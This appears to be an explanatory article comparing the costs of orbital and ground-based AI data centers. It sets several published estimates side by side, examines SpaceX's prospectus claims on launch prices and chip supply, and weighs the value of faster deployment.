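| Cost per chip per hour | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Operations, including power | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 |
| Total after spares and downtime | $2.49 | $10.91 |

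The servers are almost identical and cost more in orbit only because the financing rate is higher. The satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million, compared with $382,000 for the ground facility. That is eight times the upfront cost but 17 times the hourly cost, because the satellite lasts five years and the building lasts 15.

Launch accounts for only $1.6 million of the $3.1 million, so cheaper rockets alone would not bring the cost of computing in orbit down to the cost on the ground. At $250 per kilogram, which Nishball and colleagues say is SpaceX's aim for Starship, the launch would cost around $250,000. The satellite would still cost $1.5 million, and computing in orbit would cost about three times as much as on the ground.

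The cost of the satellite without its chips is the main difference between Nishball and colleagues' estimate and Forethought's. It is about $49 per watt of computing in their example, while Forethought's totals imply $3 to $5. The higher figure is for a single small satellite in 2026, and the lower range is what mass production might achieve. Companies would have to cut the cost per watt by at least 90% to reach that range.

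Nishball and colleagues expect costs in orbit to fall substantially but slowly. In their main forecast, orbital computing is about 30% more expensive than computing on the ground by the early 2030s and reaches parity around 2040, although the article's subtitle gives the late 2030s. They assume robots will be able to service satellites by 2032, which would extend a satellite's life from five years to ten. They also assume engineers will largely solve radiation and chip reliability problems by about 2040. If repair in orbit takes longer to develop, parity would probably come later.

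In their "Elon Musk scenario", where growth on the ground stalls after 2028, orbital computing nearly matches the cost of ground computing by the early 2030s, several years sooner. This is partly because ground data centers become more expensive, so orbit could be competitive even if computing costs more than it does now.

Forethought compared orbit with three ways of powering a data center on the ground. Over five years, a data center with solar panels and gas backup would cost $36.8 billion, one on the grid $37.6 billion, and one with solar panels and batteries $42.5 billion. An orbital data center would cost $35.0 billion at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, 5% less than solar with gas backup and 18% less than solar with batteries. The larger saving would apply to a company that cannot get a gas turbine or a grid connection, since solar with batteries would be its only option of the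 three on the ground.

Forethought's result also depends on the weight of the satellites. In the $250 case, orbit costs $48.2 billion, but the satellites weigh about 44 kg per kilowatt, three times the weight SpaceX gives for AI1. With satellites as light as AI1 at the same hardware cost, the total would be about $38 billion, roughly equal to the grid total. Forethought's cheapest case, at $30.3 billion, assumes launches at $50 per kilogram and servers 54% lighter than those on the ground. None of these totals includes idle months.

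Turyshev leaves the chips out and calculates how much a company could afford to pay for each kilogram in orbit:

(launch price + satellite cost per kg) × kg per kW ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kW

Ground infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt in this test. To match that, a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and hardware together. AI1's published weight of about 14 kg per kilowatt would raise the limit to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram.

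This simple version favors orbit by treating a five-year satellite as equal to a building that lasts much longer, but it also ignores the electricity that orbit saves. With the ground costs from the worked comparison, an AI1 operator could spend about $640 per kilogram to build and launch each satellite. If launch costs $100 per kilogram, that leaves about $920,000 to build each one, before any allowance for idle time or failures.

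Turyshev finds better prospects for chips that share a satellite with a communications service, which already pays for the antennas, steering and ground stations. SpaceX could do this by adding computers to its Starlink satellites, but the computers would have to run within the satellites' spare power and cooling capacity.

Van Berkel reaches a more favorable conclusion about inference with a less complete calculation. At $200 per kilogram and Musk's 100 watts per kilogram, launching a gigawatt costs $2 billion, which is small compared with van Berkel's figure of $35–60 billion for building a ground data center. But the paper gives no price for the satellites, so it compares only part of the cost of orbit with the full cost of building on the ground.

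Van Berkel's ground costs also differ from those of Epoch AI, which the paper cites as a source. Van Berkel attributes 35–40% of the construction cost to computing hardware, while Epoch AI attributes 68% ($30 billion of $44 billion). The difference matters because an orbital data center still needs chips but not a building. Van Berkel's figures imply that everything besides chips and networking costs about $26–41 billion, two to three times Epoch AI's estimate. At the top of that range, the ground total in the worked comparison would rise to about $45 billion, and orbit would be cheaper at a launch price of $100 per kilogram.

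| Estimate | Assumptions about orbit | Ground alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | Today's hardware and launch prices, with large improvements later | Grid power, 15-year building | Over 4 times the cost in 2026, parity around 2040 |
| Forethought | Cheap mass-produced satellites, $50–250 per kg | Grid, solar with gas, or solar with batteries | $30.3–48.2 billion in orbit, $36.8–42.5 billion on the ground |
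| Turyshev | 40 kg per kW | Infrastructure at $10,000–40,000 per kW | Launch and satellite must cost $250–1,000 per kg or less |
| van Berkel | 10 kg per kW, $200 per kg, no satellite price | $35–60 billion to build | Inference looks promising, training costs at least 100 times more |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different years. Nishball and colleagues start with what a company could buy in 2026, while Forethought estimates what orbit would cost if Starship became cheap and factories made satellites in bulk. Both estimates could be right, in which case orbit is far too expensive now but could become competitive later. The date would depend on how fast SpaceX can cut the cost of satellites as well as rockets.

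### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX first filed its prospectus on 20 May 2026. The 1 June version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that data centers in orbit can "eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time". This is a much weaker claim than Musk's forecast, in interviews, of two to three years. The company expected to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028".

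SpaceX expects energy for its satellites to cost almost nothing once they are in orbit. It also hopes to make computers cheaper by producing its own chips, which would lower its costs on the ground too.

SpaceX also says in the filing that it aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which works out to $185 or less. Forethought's estimate of $93 per kilogram assumes that each flight carries 150 tons, but according to the filing, the current Starship is designed to carry 100 tons when fully reusable, with later versions carrying twice as much. If a flight cost the same $14 million but carried 100 tons, the price would be $140 per kilogram.

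The prospectus assumes satellites with more than 100 kW of computing per ton, a level AI1 does not reach. The shortfall adds only about $430 million per gigawatt to launch costs at $100 per kilogram, but $6.4 billion at today's price.

SpaceX warned investors that orbital computing may never become commercially viable and that the timeline for launching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". The warnings show that SpaceX was unwilling to give investors Musk's date as a firm commitment, but not that it expects to fail, because companies list every risk they can think of in documents for investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

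In the filing, SpaceX also warns that orbital AI at scale would take "significantly more" chips "than are currently available to us", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*. SpaceX hopes Terafab will fill the gap, but its partners Tesla and Intel are not obliged to stay with the project.

SpaceX's low construction costs on the ground make it harder for orbit to compete. An earlier draft of the filing said the first two clusters at its Colossus II site cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. The later version says only that the costs were considerably lower than industry benchmarks. If SpaceX could build a full gigawatt at $2.7 million per megawatt, the ground total in the worked comparison would fall to about $32 billion,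 and orbit with launch at $100 per kilogram would cost a third more.

### Paying more to start sooner

A company that is short of power might choose orbit even if it costs more. Forethought points out that space could soon be the fastest place to build, whether or not it is the cheapest.

Nishball and colleagues' estimate implies that a company gains $2.0–2.5 billion per gigawatt by opening a site six months early, about a third of the revenue from those months. In the worked comparison, orbit costs $7.2 billion more than the ground at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, so an orbital site would have to open 17 to 22 months sooner to be worth the extra money. At today's launch price, it would have to open more than six years sooner.

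A company facing the seven-year wait for a grid connection in northern Virginia can generate its own power on site instead. With on-site power at $170 per megawatt-hour, the ground total is $39.1 billion, still $4.1 billion less than orbit with cheap launches. For orbit to be worth the extra cost, it would have to start 10 to 12 months sooner than the on-site plant, or the company would have to be unable to get turbines, gas or a permit.

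SpaceX brought the first cluster at its Colossus II ground site online in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. Launching a gigawatt of AI1s would take about 95 days with one full Starship flight every day. At the 2026 pace of roughly six flights a year, full loads would add only about 63 megawatts a year. Orbit would therefore be faster for a buyer only after Starship flew much more often.

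The idle months also slow deployment. Once launches begin, though, each batch of satellites can start earning money as soon as it reaches orbit, while a ground site may have to wait for a power connection before any of its chips can run.

A contract that SpaceX signed in May gives some idea of what buyers will pay for computing that is ready now. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the two Colossus sites:

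$15 billion a year ÷ (325,000 chips × 8,760 hours) = about $5.27 per chip per hour

That is roughly twice what Nishball and colleagues calculate for running a B300 on the ground, and half what they calculate for orbit in 2026. The comparison is approximate because the contract may cover several types of chip, and the price also includes ordinary processors, storage and networking. Still, it suggests that a buyer in a hurry would pay enough to cover an orbital data center that cost 30% more than one on the ground, but not one that cost four times as much. Nishball and colleagues expect the difference to fall to 30% by the early 2030s.

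Such prices may not last. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months, but a satellite needs to earn money for five years. If new chip factories and power plants made computing plentiful in the second year, SpaceX would have to sell the satellite's remaining computing time at a lower price, and it could not bring the chips back to Earth.

SpaceX might also accept losses on its first satellites to get ahead of rivals. If Starship becomes fully reusable, Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only company with cheap heavy launches for several years, and thinks it could use that time to prove its design, build up suppliers and secure the best orbits. A rival that later built a similar rocket would then have to catch up on satellites too. That lead could justify the losses to SpaceX, but customers would still compare its prices with those on the ground.
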